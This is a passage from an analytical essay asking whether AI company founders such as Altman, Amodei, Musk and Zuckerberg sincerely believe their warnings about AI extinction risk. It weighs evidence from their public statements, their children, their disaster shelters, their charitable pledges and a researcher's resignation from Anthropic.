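Lovely also retells a story from Cade Metz's book *Genius Makers* about a 2014 dinner to which Zuckerberg invited Musk. Zuckerberg and several Facebook researchers tried to persuade Musk that his fears about AI were baseless. According to Metz, Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like his would harm the world. He evidently expected talk of doom to lead to regulation of Facebook, the opposite of what the hype hypothesis predicts for such a company.

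A good objection to Lovely's argument is that start-ups and established companies have different incentives. In 2023 OpenAI and Anthropic had little to sell except AI, and they needed investors and recruits to believe that it would be immensely powerful. Microsoft and Apple already had hundreds of millions of customers, who would rather not think about human extinction while using their products.

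A reader commenting on the Obsolete essay made a related point, quoting a paper on open-source AI (models that anyone can download and modify). GitHub, which Microsoft owns, had argued against regulating open-source AI, while OpenAI, Microsoft's partner, had argued that models above a certain threshold should not be open. Each position suited the company that took it, and Microsoft stood to gain from both.

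Lovely's evidence is therefore consistent with a narrower hype hypothesis, limited to start-ups that lead the field. Mensch's case is too, because his start-up doesn't lead the field. But an observer can find a commercial motive for almost any statement by someone who has a company. For example, an observer could interpret a warning from Altman as advertising and a reassurance as an attempt to calm his customers.

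Statements from before the companies existed avoid most of this problem. Altman had no AI product to promote in February 2015, more than seven years before ChatGPT, and Musk's 2014 warning came nine years before he founded xAI. Lovely says he would bet that the founders' decade-old remarks are close to what they thought at the time. The remarks may have helped attract people to OpenAI, which Altman and Musk soon co-founded, but it is hard to see them as marketing in the usual sense. They are good evidence that both men once took the danger seriously, though they can't show that either still did in 2026, after building a very valuable company.

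Lovely also reports hearsay from an unnamed employee of a leading AI company, who told him that the founders' concern was usually "quite genuine". The employee said they had discussed it in private with nearly everyone relevant. They may have been right, but would also have had reasons to defend the people in charge.

### Did the warnings soften as the companies grew?

By the end of 2024, Lovely thought that Altman and Amodei had come to talk less about extinction and more about AI's benefits as their companies grew and they had to deal with investors, lawyers and regulators. He considered fear of regulation perhaps the most important of these pressures, but allowed that the two men might simply have changed their minds.

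This pattern is a problem for the simplest form of the hype hypothesis. If fear helps companies sell AI, their leaders should spread more of it as they have more to sell. Lovely suggested that the companies no longer needed fear, if they ever had, because investors and engineers were already eager. That makes the hypothesis fit the pattern, but then both warnings and silence would be consistent with it.

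The events of 2026 don't fit his pattern. Amodei published his strongest call to slow down when Anthropic was, according to Axios, weeks from a share sale that could value it at $2 trillion. Altman, who had grown more cheerful over the previous three years, agreed with him. Neither returned to the language of 2015, but both had reversed their positions on speed while their companies were larger than ever.

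The timing of the share sale made some people suspect marketing, but the change had started earlier. Amodei's January essay was already gloomier than his 2024 interviews, and by July the Future of Life Institute was reporting that Anthropic, OpenAI and Hassabis had all endorsed the option of slowing or pausing, each on the condition that well-resourced rivals in several countries, including China, stop at the same time. These endorsements commit them to little, because the condition may never be met.

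The speed of AI's progress and the Hugging Face incident explain the change at least as well as a wish to sell shares does. Pressure from employees probably contributed too, since Amodei's essay followed within days of Coxon's post. Self-interest could still have shaped what he asked for. Amodei wrote that a coordinated slowdown would let companies do safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", which would appeal to a company near the front. Clara, the imaginary self-interested founder, could support a slowdown for the same reason. Amodei also committed Anthropic to accept outside evaluators whether or not its rivals did. The companies' later actions are better evidence than his essay.

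### People who would accept humanity's replacement

Karen Hao described people who would be content for machines to replace humanity. They would have no reason to warn anyone, so their silence would not show that they thought AI was safe.

Larry Page, the co-founder and former chief executive of Google, is the technology founder most often linked to this view. Lovely writes that, according to several independent sources, Page has privately dismissed efforts to prevent extinction by AI as "speciesist" and "sentimental nonsense". The physicist Max Tegmark recalls in his book *Life 3.0* that Page called digital life the "natural and desirable next step" in cosmic evolution at Musk's birthday party in 2015. Landymore gives this account in *Top AI Industry Figures Secretly Hoping AI Will Wipe Out Humankind*, taking it from a Wall Street Journal essay by David Price.

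All of this is hearsay, and Tegmark is president of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the outcome that Page supposedly welcomed. The accounts are consistent enough that Page probably said something like this, but a remark at a party may have been meant to provoke, and nobody quotes him explaining what he would want to happen to the people alive at the time.

Richard Sutton, a Turing Award winner, told Price that there was nothing "sacred" about humanity's biological form of life. He compared creating AI to having a child, and asked whether a parent would want a button that turned the child off for doing the wrong thing. If humans were really holding the universe back from being as good as it could be, he said, "I think it would be OK" for them to lose their place. That is a conditional statement about value, which is very different from the secret hope for extinction in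 Landymore's headline. Sutton is a researcher and, as Landymore acknowledges, doesn't make the decisions at a large technology company.

The number of leaders who agree with him is unknown. Jaron Lanier, a pioneer of virtual reality and a critic of Silicon Valley, told Price that only a few people hold such beliefs but that they are in very influential positions. He didn't name them. Musk said in 2025 that AI would be in charge in the long run, "not humans", but this was a prediction, and he has called AI a threat for more than a decade.

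## Whether AI leaders have children, and what it shows

Raising a child takes about two decades, so the decision to have one might seem to reveal more about the future a person expects than what they say in an interview. In August 2025, Karen Hao told The Irish Times that many of the people building AI "choose not to have children" because they don't expect the world to last much longer. If this were true of the heads of AI companies, it would be good evidence that they believe their own warnings.

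### Whom Hao was describing

The newspaper's headline put Hao's remark straight after the words "AI tech bosses", so most readers would take it to be about chief executives. The article is less clear. The interviewer narrates her question to Hao instead of quoting it. She writes first about "tech bosses", then about AI researchers negotiating pay packages of $250 million, and then wonders whether "they" have thought about their children's future. Hao's "many of them" could refer to the bosses, the researchers or both.

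Hao named nobody and gave no numbers, and the article doesn't link the claim to any passage in her book. She does know the industry well, having spent three days inside OpenAI in 2019 and interviewed many of its current and former employees for the book. But she told Democracy Now! in *Karen Hao on How AI Colonialism Is Threatening the World* (2025) that OpenAI had refused to speak to her for three years after her first article, so she is more likely to have heard about the family plans of its staff than those of its leaders.

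In the same interview, Hao divided believers in human-level AI into "boomers", who expect it to bring utopia, and "doomers", who expect it to destroy humanity. Only the doomers would have the reason she gave for not having children. In September 2025 a student interviewer asked her what the heads of these companies think they are doing. Hao suspected they tell themselves that it is all worth it because they will either reach utopia or prevent dystopia (Arjomand, *A Conversation with Karen Hao*). A leader who believes this could still be frightened, but doesn't seem to have given up on the future.

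### What four leaders told an expectant father

The most direct evidence comes from *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist*, a documentary that opened in March 2026. Ostrovsky (2026) reported in *I Have This Baby on the Way. Are We Doomed?* that Daniel Roher began work on the film in 2023, around the time he and his wife found out they were having a baby. Roher and his co-director, Charlie Tyrell, asked leaders of AI companies whether it was still safe to have children.

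Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, said that it was "a great time to have a kid" and that she would probably have another at some point. Sam Altman called parenthood exciting and overwhelming, and said he was staying up every night reading books about raising a child. He wasn't worried about children growing up with AI, although he thought they would never match its raw IQ. These comments appear in Briefly's *The AI industry's biggest names have thoughts on whether you should have kids*, an extract from a Business Insider article. Demis Hassabis said that having children was a wonderful idea, according to Lee, a reporter for the Korean site DigitalToday.

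Dario Amodei was the least encouraging. He said there was too much uncertainty to give a good answer and advised people to do whatever they were going to do anyway. This amounts to leaving AI out of the decision, though Lee interpreted it as a reason to hesitate. The advice is also consistent with almost any p(doom), including the 25% chance Amodei gave in 2025 of things going very badly. A couple who can't affect the risk and would be glad to have had a child even for a few years might make the same choice whether the risk is 1% or 25%.

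None of these answers is strong evidence of what the four expect. Roher had a baby on the way, and few people would tell an expectant father that he had made a mistake. Saying so would also have brought the head of an AI company bad publicity. A leader who privately expected a catastrophe would therefore probably have given much the same answer as one who didn't.

Tristan Harris, who co-founded the Center for Humane Technology and doesn't run an AI company, was blunter. Roher told him about the baby and asked, "Are we doomed?" Harris said it was not good news.

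Roher doubted that he would get candid answers, at least from Altman. He told Ostrovsky that a man about to become one of the most powerful in the world would not risk "saying something stupid to some schmuck". He also told Vanity Fair that everything Altman says and does is calculated, according to IBTimes Singapore's *'The AI Doc' Directors Call the AI Economy a Ponzi Scheme* (2026). Hao describes Altman as good at telling people what they need to hear. When she asked boomers and doomers about him, each group said he was one of them.

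The film's sample is also incomplete. Tyrell said Musk agreed to take part and then stopped replying. Associated Press' *Dueling documentaries illuminate the promise and perils of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that Roher also tried and failed to interview Mark Zuckerberg. Roher explained Zuckerberg's absence by saying he is "like a lizard man", which suggests Roher may not have tried very hard to get the interview.

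### Leaders who speak as parents, and one who is waiting

Several leaders have talked publicly about their own families outside the film, or have explained why they are waiting:

- **Sam Altman** has a son, who arrived in February 2025, and describes himself as "extremely kid-pilled", according to VnExpress' *How tech titans raise their children in the digital age*.
- **Mark Zuckerberg** has three daughters. He said in 2024 that the most important things for children to learn were values and how to think critically.
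- **Elon Musk** has often mentioned his many children as his own contribution to raising the birth rate.
- **Alexandr Wang**, Meta's head of AI, told the podcaster Shawn Ryan in June 2025 that he wanted to wait until devices that connect brains to computers, such as those Musk's company Neuralink is developing, worked properly. He reasoned that a brain adapts most easily in its first few years, so a child who had such a device early would learn to use it far better than an adult could.

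Wang's reason is nearly the opposite of the one Hao gave. He is putting off having children because he expects the future to be technologically remarkable and wants them to be ready for it. A count of childless leaders would include him as support for Hao's claim, so counting is not enough to test a claim about why people don't have children.

Altman's remarks are consistent with expecting his son to grow up. He has predicted that his child probably won't go to college because education will be fundamentally different in 18 years (eWeek, *Sam Altman's Most Honest AI Interview Ever Is Wild*). As a parent, he tends to raise everyday worries about AI. He told the podcaster Laurie Segall that he would not let his son use AI for a while (Fox News, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says he hopes ...*), and he conceded in June 2025 that growing up with AI was "not all going to be good" (Fortune, 2025).

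Altman risks little by making predictions about college, but he also had the child. Having a child still doesn't show that he thinks extinction is very unlikely. If he thought there was a 20% chance of a catastrophe before his son turned 20, the boy would still have roughly an 80% chance of growing up, better odds than most parents in history could offer. Before modern medicine, about half of all children died before adulthood, and people had them anyway. A catastrophe is different because it would kill every child at once, so parents couldn't hope that some of theirs would survive. But parents who want a child badly enough might accept that too.

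### Musk's argument about birth rates

Musk combines fear of extinction with enthusiasm for children more openly than any other leader. In October 2024, the same month he put the chance of AI going bad at 10% to 20%, he advised people thinking about having a family to "start immediately" and not to worry so much about the cost, according to Fortune (2024). So at least one leader who says AI might kill everyone draws the opposite conclusion from the one Hao described.

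Musk reasons that falling birth rates are themselves a threat to civilisation. In a conversation with the financier Michael Milken in May 2024, he urged everybody in the audience to have at least three children (Hetzner, 2024, *Elon Musk's doomerist hobby is falling to sleep at night*). He had recently warned that America was "trending towards extinction", after its fertility rate fell to the lowest level since records began in the 1930s. He also believes that Earth may be the only place in the universe with life, and that humanity must settle other planets before some disaster destroys it here. A larger population would presumably make settling them easier.

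His use of the word "extinction" is questionable. If each American generation were a fifth smaller than the last and nobody moved to the country, a population of 330 million would take nearly 800 years to fall to one million, assuming 30 years per generation. A low birth rate could cause serious problems long before then, but it isn't an existential risk in the way that an uncontrollable AI might be, because people would have centuries to start having more children.

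The argument is still some evidence of what Musk values. He talks about humanity's survival over centuries, which is an impartial concern for future generations, and by then he had been worrying publicly about AI for a decade. But the evidence is weaker than it looks, because someone who wanted a large family for ordinary reasons would also find the argument convenient.

### How many childless leaders would be surprising?

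If three of eight AI company leaders were found to have no children, whether this supported Hao would depend on how many comparable people are childless for reasons unrelated to AI.

Suppose the figure is 20%, and that each leader is an independent case. The probability that exactly *k* of the eight are childless is

C(8, *k*) × 0.2^*k* × 0.8^(8 − *k*)

where C(8, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* people from eight. This gives about 17% for none, 34% for one and 29% for two, which add up to 80%. Three or more of the eight would therefore be childless about 20% of the time by chance alone, so nobody should be surprised to find three.

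The answer depends heavily on the 20%, which is invented. *Anna and Oliver discuss Children and X-Risk*, an online discussion about whether people who work on existential risk should have children, contains a hint of what a real figure might be. One participant had collected data on a group of powerful women, 26% of whom had no children, and another compared this with a figure of 15%. Someone also asked how old the women were, since some might still become mothers.

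| Share of comparable people who are childless | Chance of three or more out of eight | Chance of five or more out of eight |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 11% | 0.3% |
| 20% | 20% | 1% |
| 26% | 35% | 3% |

Five childless leaders out of eight would be unlikely to occur by chance at any of these rates, but the rates would have to come from a group of similar people. AI company leaders are mostly rich men who work very long hours, and some are still young. Wang was 28 when he explained why he was waiting, and many people that age with no interest in AI don't have children either. Some people also keep their families out of the news, so an observer can't assume that leaders who never mention children have none.

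Even a reliable count would show little about any single leader. If 30% of leaders who fear extinction were childless, compared with 20% of those who don't, learning that a leader was childless would multiply the odds that he feared extinction by only 1.5. Learning that he had children would lower those odds by an eighth. These figures are also invented, but as long as most leaders in both groups have children, having them can't be strong evidence that a leader doesn't fear extinction.

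### Employees, campaigners and people on forums

Most people who say that AI affects their family plans do not run companies. On online forums about AI risk, some say they have put off having children or decided against another one because they expect advanced AI soon. Others who are just as worried have gone ahead, often arguing that a happy childhood is worth having however it ends. People who post on these forums are not typical even of AI researchers, and those whose plans haven't changed have less reason to join the discussion.

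Some well-known figures have advised other people not to have children. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a campaigner who expects superintelligence to kill everyone, does so in *The AI Doc*, according to Associated Press. Mo Gawdat, a former chief business officer of Google X, the company's lab for experimental projects, said on a podcast in 2023 that people who weren't yet parents should wait. He is probably the closest example of a technology boss publicly making the connection Hao described. But he had already left Google, and his reasons included the economy, geopolitics and climate change as well as AI, according to Palmer's *Hold off from having kids*.

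Gawdat's argument also shows why childlessness would be poor evidence of indifference to future generations. He asked whether anyone who really loved their children would want to expose them to all this. On his view, people may stay childless out of care for the children they might have had. Hao was replying to an Irish Times interviewer who had asked why the bosses didn't seem to care about their children's future. Her explanation, if right, means that the bosses without children take the danger very seriously, though her reply could easily give the impression that they just have no children to care about.

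Hao then discussed people who would be glad to see a superior intelligence replace humanity, and they may also be more common among staff than among bosses. The writer Jasmine Sun described a conference workshop where someone told her he was more worried about "the monkeys", meaning humans, still being in charge after AI surpassed them. She didn't think the view was common inside AI companies, according to Qureshi, who summarised a podcast interview with her in 2026. People with that view might not want children even if they don't expect the world to end soon.

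Childlessness is harder to interpret among employees than among leaders, because many people in AI laboratories are in their twenties or early thirties. A journalist who interviewed a hundred of them would find many without children, and some would mention existential risk when asked why. A few of those might well change their minds at 35, as people who once blamed their careers or house prices do. Following the same employees for ten years would be a better test than asking them once.

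### Does parenthood make people care more about the future?

The Irish Times interviewer and many of her readers would assume that parents care more about the future than other people do. A commenter in the online discussion *Would you have a baby in 2024* says so outright: "Having kids will make you care more about the future." The idea also came up in Altman's August 2025 interview with the journalist Emily Chang, which Smith (2025) covered in Fortune as a story about raising a child and making better decisions for humanity.

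It is hard to test whether having children makes people more concerned about the future. A survey might find that parents worry more about the climate than non-parents, but parents are also older on average and differ in income, religion and where they live, any of which could explain the gap. A better test follows the same people over time to see whether their views change when they have a child.

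In *The impact of parenthood on environmental attitudes and behaviour* (2018), Gregory Thomas and colleagues tested what they called the legacy hypothesis, that people become more concerned about the environment once they have a child who will inherit it. They used data from Understanding Society, a large annual survey of the same British households, so they could compare people's answers before and after they had a child.

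The study found little support for the hypothesis. New parents did a few environmentally friendly things slightly less often than before. Only those who had already been very concerned about the environment became more eager to live sustainably after a first child, and the increase was small.

Green behaviour probably drops because new parents are tired and short of time. If so, the result may not apply to billionaires, who can pay for help. The survey also asked about everyday habits, and someone who drives more after having a baby might still have become more anxious about the world in 2080. So the study doesn't rule out that parenthood affects how people think about human extinction. But if having a child hardly changes what ordinary people do about a danger they hear about every day, nobody should assume without evidence that it makes a chief executive more careful with AI.

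Roher's experience suggests that parenthood can at least draw someone's attention to a danger. He wondered what kind of world his child would inherit, and he told Democracy Now!'s *The AI Doc* (2026) that he was still "really scared" more than two years after starting the film. He also cancelled his ChatGPT subscription, although Ostrovsky reports that this was after OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon. But Roher had already chosen to make a film about AI and the future of humanity, so he more closely resembles the British parents who were worried before they had children.

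Among the leaders themselves, Altman's positions can be compared before and after he became a father, though this is only one case. His son was born in February 2025, three months before he turned against government licensing of AI in his testimony to Congress. If fatherhood had made him more cautious, his policy positions didn't yet show it. Hao attributes the change to the arrival of the Trump administration, which was much less interested in regulating AI than its predecessor. Altman agreed in September 2026 that companies needed to slow down, but the Hugging Face incident explains that at least as well as fatherhood does.

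A parent may also be concerned only for their own family, and Hao said in the same Irish Times interview that the people running AI companies can afford bunkers.

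## How leaders use their wealth: shelters, gifts and shares

Karen Hao's remark about bunkers has some basis. Sam Altman told the New Yorker in 2016 that he had stocked up for a disaster, and Mark Zuckerberg's estate in Hawaii reportedly includes an underground shelter. Both men have spent money to protect themselves, but it isn't obvious that they had AI in mind.

### Altman's stockpile and Zuckerberg's shelter

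Altman told the magazine that when his friends got drunk, they talked about how the world would end, according to Fortune (2023). His first example was a lethal synthetic virus, which he thought had some chance of getting out within twenty years because a Dutch laboratory had made bird flu much more contagious five years earlier. The other popular scenarios were an attack by AI and a nuclear war over scarce resources. Altman said he had guns, gas masks from the Israeli army, gold, batteries, water, antibiotics and potassium iodide, as well as land on the Californian coast that he could fly to. If a pandemic came, his backup plan was to go with the investor Peter Thiel to Thiel's house in New Zealand, according to the extract in SFist (2016).

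Fortune's summary combines the last two scenarios, so that AI uprisings cause the fight over resources. This makes AI a bigger part of his preparations than it is in the original.

The evidence for the stockpile is Altman's own word. Apart from the land, it can't have cost him much. Either of the two McLarens he owned at the time probably cost more than all the supplies he listed. He also seems to worry about other things. In a passage of the profile that Afflictor quotes, his mother said he would call her about a headache he had already looked up online, and she would have to reassure him that he didn't have meningitis. Someone who worries like this might buy gas masks whatever he thought about AI.

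The main account of Zuckerberg's estate on the island of Kauai is a Wired investigation from December 2023. According to Fortune (2024), Wired obtained plans and spoke to some of the workers, who were under strict nondisclosure agreements. The plans showed two mansions totalling about 57,000 square feet and a tunnel to a 5,000-square-foot shelter. Wired, quoted in Boing Boing (2024), describes the shelter's door as metal filled with concrete, as in a bomb shelter. The estate would have its own water, energy and food.

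Zuckerberg denies that his Hawaii shelter is a doomsday bunker (Smith, 2024, *Mark Zuckerberg insists the 5,000-square-foot underground structure in his secret Hawaii compound*). He may be telling the truth. Hawaii gets hurricanes, billionaires have reason to fear kidnappers, and the shelter is less than a tenth the size of the mansions.

By February 2026 the property covered more than 2,300 acres and was worth $300 million, according to Fortune (2026). That is 0.15% of a $200 billion fortune, which is roughly the size of Zuckerberg's. For a person with $1 million, the same share would be $1,500, and most of it would go on land and ordinary houses.

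Other rich people have made similar preparations. The journalist Evan Osnos described them in a 2017 New Yorker article, which he discussed in Fresh Air's *Why Some Silicon Valley Tech Executives Are Bunkering Down For Doomsday*. Some technology executives were storing weapons and food, and a few were preparing luxury bunkers. Much of their fear was of other people. The economist Robert Johnson, whom Osnos interviewed, had heard hedge-fund managers and other wealthy Americans talk about refuges in New Zealand. An account in Naked Capitalism (2017) connects this talk with fear of "anarchic social collapse".

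### Which disasters a shelter helps against

| Disaster | What would help | What could go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered pandemic | Remote land, masks, stored food | The owner may arrive infected, and antibiotics don't work on viruses |
| Nuclear war | An underground shelter, potassium iodide | Potassium iodide protects only the thyroid gland, and only from radioactive iodine |
| Riots or the collapse of government | Guns, gold, distance from cities | Pilots and guards may put their own families first |
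| AI cyberattack that cuts off power and payments | Independent energy, water and food | Supplies run out |
| Superintelligence that sets out to kill everyone | Probably nothing | It could find the shelter or make the planet uninhabitable |

A shelter is therefore useful mainly in AI disasters that stop well short of extinction. For example, if a swarm of AI agents took over the internet, as Dario Amodei fears could happen, people in a house with its own power and food could manage without the internet for a while.

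Ada, the imaginary founder who thinks AI is harmless, declined a place in a shelter. A real founder with her views might accept one, because she could fear riots or pandemics as much as anyone. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 50% of billionaires who fear AI have a shelter, as do 40% of those who don't. The likelihood ratio is then 1.25, so owning a shelter is only slightly better evidence of fearing AI than a worried remark in an interview.

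Mark Zuckerberg has one of the best-known shelters in the technology industry, yet he has dismissed fears of an AI takeover.

Even a shelter built out of fear of AI would protect only one household. Max Levchin, a co-founder of PayPal, told Osnos that preparing for survival was a moral miscalculation. He said he asked people who feared the "pitchforks" how much they had given to their local homeless shelter, according to MetaFilter's *Doomsday Prep for the Super Rich* (2017). He was talking about inequality, but the argument also applies to AI. A good enough shelter might even do harm, because Clara, the self-interested founder, would put everyone else at more risk if she felt safe herself.

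### What Anthropic's founders have pledged

Donors can promise money, give up ownership of it and spend it on a cause, and they can stop after any step. Anthropic's founders have promised a lot of money.

In his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all seven co-founders would give away 80% of their wealth. He criticised the "cynical and nihilistic" attitude of rich people in technology who regard philanthropy as inevitably fraudulent or useless (NDTV, *Co-Founders Pledged To Donate 80% Of Our Wealth*). This part of the essay was about the danger of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society" (Fortune, 2026). Someone who thought AI posed no existential risk could share this serious worry.

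The value of the promise has risen quickly. Each founder has about 240 million shares, according to *Anthropic's 7 co-founders are each worth $14 billion already* (Lichtenberg, 2026). The table uses Forbes' estimate of their wealth for January, the last private share price for October and stock-market prices for November.

| Date in 2026 | One founder's holding | 80% to give away | 20% to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
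| January | $3.7 billion | $3.0 billion | $0.7 billion |
| October | $14.1 billion | $11.3 billion | $2.8 billion |
| 18 November, offer price of $83 | $19.9 billion | $15.9 billion | $4.0 billion |
| 23 November, closing price of $87.64 | $21.0 billion | $16.8 billion | $4.2 billion |

A founder who keeps the promise to give away 80% would still have about $4 billion, more than the founder's estimated fortune when Amodei announced it. The founders would therefore lose a lot of power, but they could still afford any comfort most people can imagine.

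These figures are also unstable. The shares opened at $111.50 on 19 November and closed at $88.91 the next day, so each founder lost $5.4 billion on paper. The shares fell again on 23 November, even though Nvidia's reinstatement of Jensen Huang as chief executive had lifted the Nasdaq index by about 6%.

The founders can still withdraw their pledges, which Anthropic described in the document it filed before the share sale as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent, according to *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026). They have not decided on recipients, amounts or dates. They also agreed not to sell their shares for up to 365 days after 18 November, although some may become available after about 180 days. At least one founder was about to give to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children, according to the Treasury secretary in KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes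 for a charitable windfall*. Almost all of the pledge, worth $112 billion at the offer price, has yet to be given.

Anthropic disclosed the founders' holdings in its filing, so outsiders can check them. The gifts will be harder to follow. Donor-advised funds, accounts that hold money intended for charity, have no deadline for paying it out, and the public often can't tell which donor's money went where.

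Other motives could explain the pledge. It makes a good impression before a share sale, and it may attract employees who want their work to do good. Tax relief also makes giving cheaper and can influence its timing, but it can't be the whole explanation, because founders would still be richer if they kept the money. Suppose a founder has $100 of shares that cost almost nothing, and pays 20% tax on gains and 37% on other income. Selling the shares leaves $80. Giving them away saves at most $37 in tax, so the gift still costs the founder at least $43.

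The pledge is weak evidence of how much the founders worry about extinction in particular. A founder who expected AI either to kill everyone or to make everyone rich would have little use for a private fortune, and would lose little by pledging it. Someone who thought catastrophe might be close would also want to spend early, because money for preventing it is useless afterwards. The founders' agreement not to sell limits what they can do now, but it doesn't stop them from naming AI safety groups as recipients.

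### The company's money and an investor's example

Anthropic has also transferred 5% of its shares, worth about $74 billion on 23 November, to its own Public Benefit Fund. This goes further than a promise, but Anthropic owns the fund outright and hasn't said when it will distribute the money. The founders together own about a tenth of the company, so they bear roughly a tenth of the cost.

The company also matches shares its employees pledge to charity, at three to one for longer-serving staff and one to one for newer staff. About half the staff take part. The matching may produce enormous donations, but it is also valuable to the company, which competes for researchers.

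Anthropic's more specific commitments are smaller: $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, $150 million for a fellowship that places people at non-profits, and $50 million for charities around San Francisco. It has also given $40 million to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards. Only this last sum, 9% of the total, is aimed at making AI itself safer. Canelakes counts it as policy spending rather than charity, and a critic could say Anthropic wants rules that suit it. The total leaves out safety research by Anthropic's own staff, which may well cost more but also improves its products.

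One of Anthropic's early investors has gone further than its founders. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic shares into a non-profit in 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, a spokesperson told the New York Times. They didn't name the non-profit, so outsiders can't fully verify this. But since 2014 their philanthropic organisation, Coefficient Giving, has directed more than $8 billion to causes including AI safety. Moskovitz's example shows what a worried rich person can do, but he doesn't run an AI company, so it isn't evidence of what AI company leaders think.

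### Musk's foundation and Altman's pledge

In January 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million, roughly a thousandth of his wealth, to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI safe. The institute confirmed the gift, which Musk made before he co-founded OpenAI. AI safety was then an obscure cause, and a gift to a hospital would probably have brought him more goodwill.

Musk's foundation still lists safe AI as one of its five priorities, according to Observer's *Why Tech’s Richest Founders Keep Their Billion-Dollar Foundations Offline* (2026). He also signed the Giving Pledge in 2012. The amounts become much smaller at each step from promise to spending:

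| Step | Approximate amount |
|---|---|
| More than half of his wealth, which he promised in 2012 | Over $500 billion, if he is worth $1 trillion |
| Assets of the Musk Foundation at the end of 2025 | $16 billion |
| Money the foundation paid out, mid-2020 to 2025 | $1.4 billion |
| The part that went to neither his school charity nor a donor-advised fund | $400 million |
| The part that went to AI safety | Unknown |

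Most of these figures come from The Economist's *Elon Musk's foundation is opaque, miserly and self-serving*, which examined tax filings from July 2020 to the end of 2024, and from JawaPos' *Donasi Yayasan Musk Capai Rp 7,29 Triliun* (2026), which covers 2025. Well over half the money went to The Foundation, a charity that Musk started to build schools in Texas. It had spent little of what it received, and in 2024 it reported less than $1 million in annual expenses and nearly $780 million in net assets.

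The Economist found no strategy in the remaining gifts, which ranged from spinal medicine to sea-lion conservation. An AI safety group could easily be among the smaller recipients, or could have received money through the donor-advised fund. But even if the whole $400 million had gone to AI safety, that would be 0.04% of a trillion-dollar fortune.

Musk's other motives are easier to identify. He gave the foundation about $8 billion in Tesla shares in 2021 and 2022, when he faced a very large tax bill. Another filing connected a gift of about $100 million in shares with "year-end tax planning", according to Hindustan Times' *Elon Musk philanthropy*. In 2025 the foundation gave about $15 million to two organisations in Memphis, where xAI has a large data centre. Musk reportedly spends about an hour a week on the foundation (Tronco, 2026, *Elon Musk spends about an hour a week*).

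Musk would probably say that this is the wrong evidence to consider. According to The Economist, he regards his companies as his gift to humanity. SpaceX is his means of settling other planets, though this might not protect humanity from a superintelligence that can also build rockets. If he is sincere, SpaceX is by far his largest investment in human survival. But he became the first trillionaire when SpaceX went public, so investing in it wasn't a sacrifice, and someone without his beliefs would also have had reason to do it.

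In November 2026 Elon Musk promised to give every child in America one of his own SpaceX shares each year. He wrote that it was "Vital that children have a stake in the future", according to Teslarati's *Elon Musk will give every American kid a SpaceX share every year* (2026). The first round would cost him about $9 billion. He can't transfer the shares until June 2027. The gift would help children who are already alive, but only if the world survives. It would also give millions of families a reason to want SpaceX to succeed. Musk advised the children to keep their shares.

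Altman publicly signed the Giving Pledge in 2024, but the pledge isn't binding and doesn't require him to give anything to AI safety. Musk has given away only a small fraction of his fortune in the 14 years since he signed it.

### What leaders earn from AI

For years Altman appeared to have made a much larger sacrifice. He told US senators in May 2023 that he had no equity in OpenAI and that his pay was enough to cover health insurance. OpenAI later said he had a small indirect interest through an investment fund. He still received no stake when OpenAI reorganised its business in October 2025.

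Altman told senators under oath that he had no stake in OpenAI, which the company's investors could check. An Anthropic founder owns about 1.4% of Anthropic. A similar stake in a company worth $1 trillion would be worth $14 billion, so Altman may have passed up a fortune.

Altman's lack of shares in OpenAI is still weak evidence about whether he expects extinction. He was already rich from other investments, and having no shares made him look disinterested when he spoke to lawmakers. He could also have accepted going without them if he mainly wanted influence, because he ran the company either way. And a chief executive without shares can ask for some later. The papers from Musk's lawsuit contain better evidence of what OpenAI's founders wanted to earn.

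Anthropic's founders have the more ordinary incentive to protect the value of their shares. If the share price fell by 10% from its level on 23 November, each would lose about $2.1 billion. A founder who really intends to give away 80% would personally lose only about $420 million, so the pledge should make it easier to accept a costly delay.

It could also have the opposite effect. Ben, the founder who joins the race to make it safer, could tell himself that every extra $1 billion he earns will provide $800 million for good causes. He would then feel both a moral duty and a financial incentive to grow his company. Motivated reasoning could become harder to notice, because slowing down would seem to take money from charity.

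### An employee who left before his shares vested

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic after four months. Employees there have to stay for six months to keep their shares, so he left two months too early, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. He was 27 and had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*.

The value of Coxon's shares is not public. If Anthropic had granted him $4 million of shares over four years, for example, an eighth of them, worth $500,000, would have vested in November. He has also given up his salary and the chance to earn the rest. That could be a large part of a young researcher's wealth, whereas Anthropic's founders, who have not yet kept their pledge, would still be billionaires after doing so.

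He is the source for the details, but Anthropic knows when he joined and could have contradicted him. He might have disliked the job or wanted the attention he got. But attention doesn't explain the timing very well, because if he had waited until November, he could have kept his first shares and resigned just before the company went public.

Coxon told Axios that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He was answering the suspicion that his warning was marketing, which is less plausible because he has no Anthropic shares. NDTV's *Anthropic Whistleblower Left Money On The Table To Warn Against AI Threat* changed his point, reporting that he didn't want to make Anthropic more valuable if he no longer believed in what it was building.

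His resignation is good evidence that he believes AI could kill everyone, but weaker evidence of what his former bosses believe. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" in the danger. His sacrifice makes it more likely that he reported his impression honestly, but he could have misjudged them. He had been at Anthropic only a short time, and frightened people may notice fear in others more readily.

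He still owns shares in OpenAI, his previous employer. They make his sacrifice smaller than it first appears, but they are also evidence of his sincerity, because he accused both companies of acting irresponsibly, which could have lowered the value of his remaining shares.

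## The OpenAI founders' private papers in court

Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI made public several years of its founders' emails, texts and private notes. The founders wrote most of this material before OpenAI had much to sell, and presumably without expecting a jury to read it.

### How the papers became public

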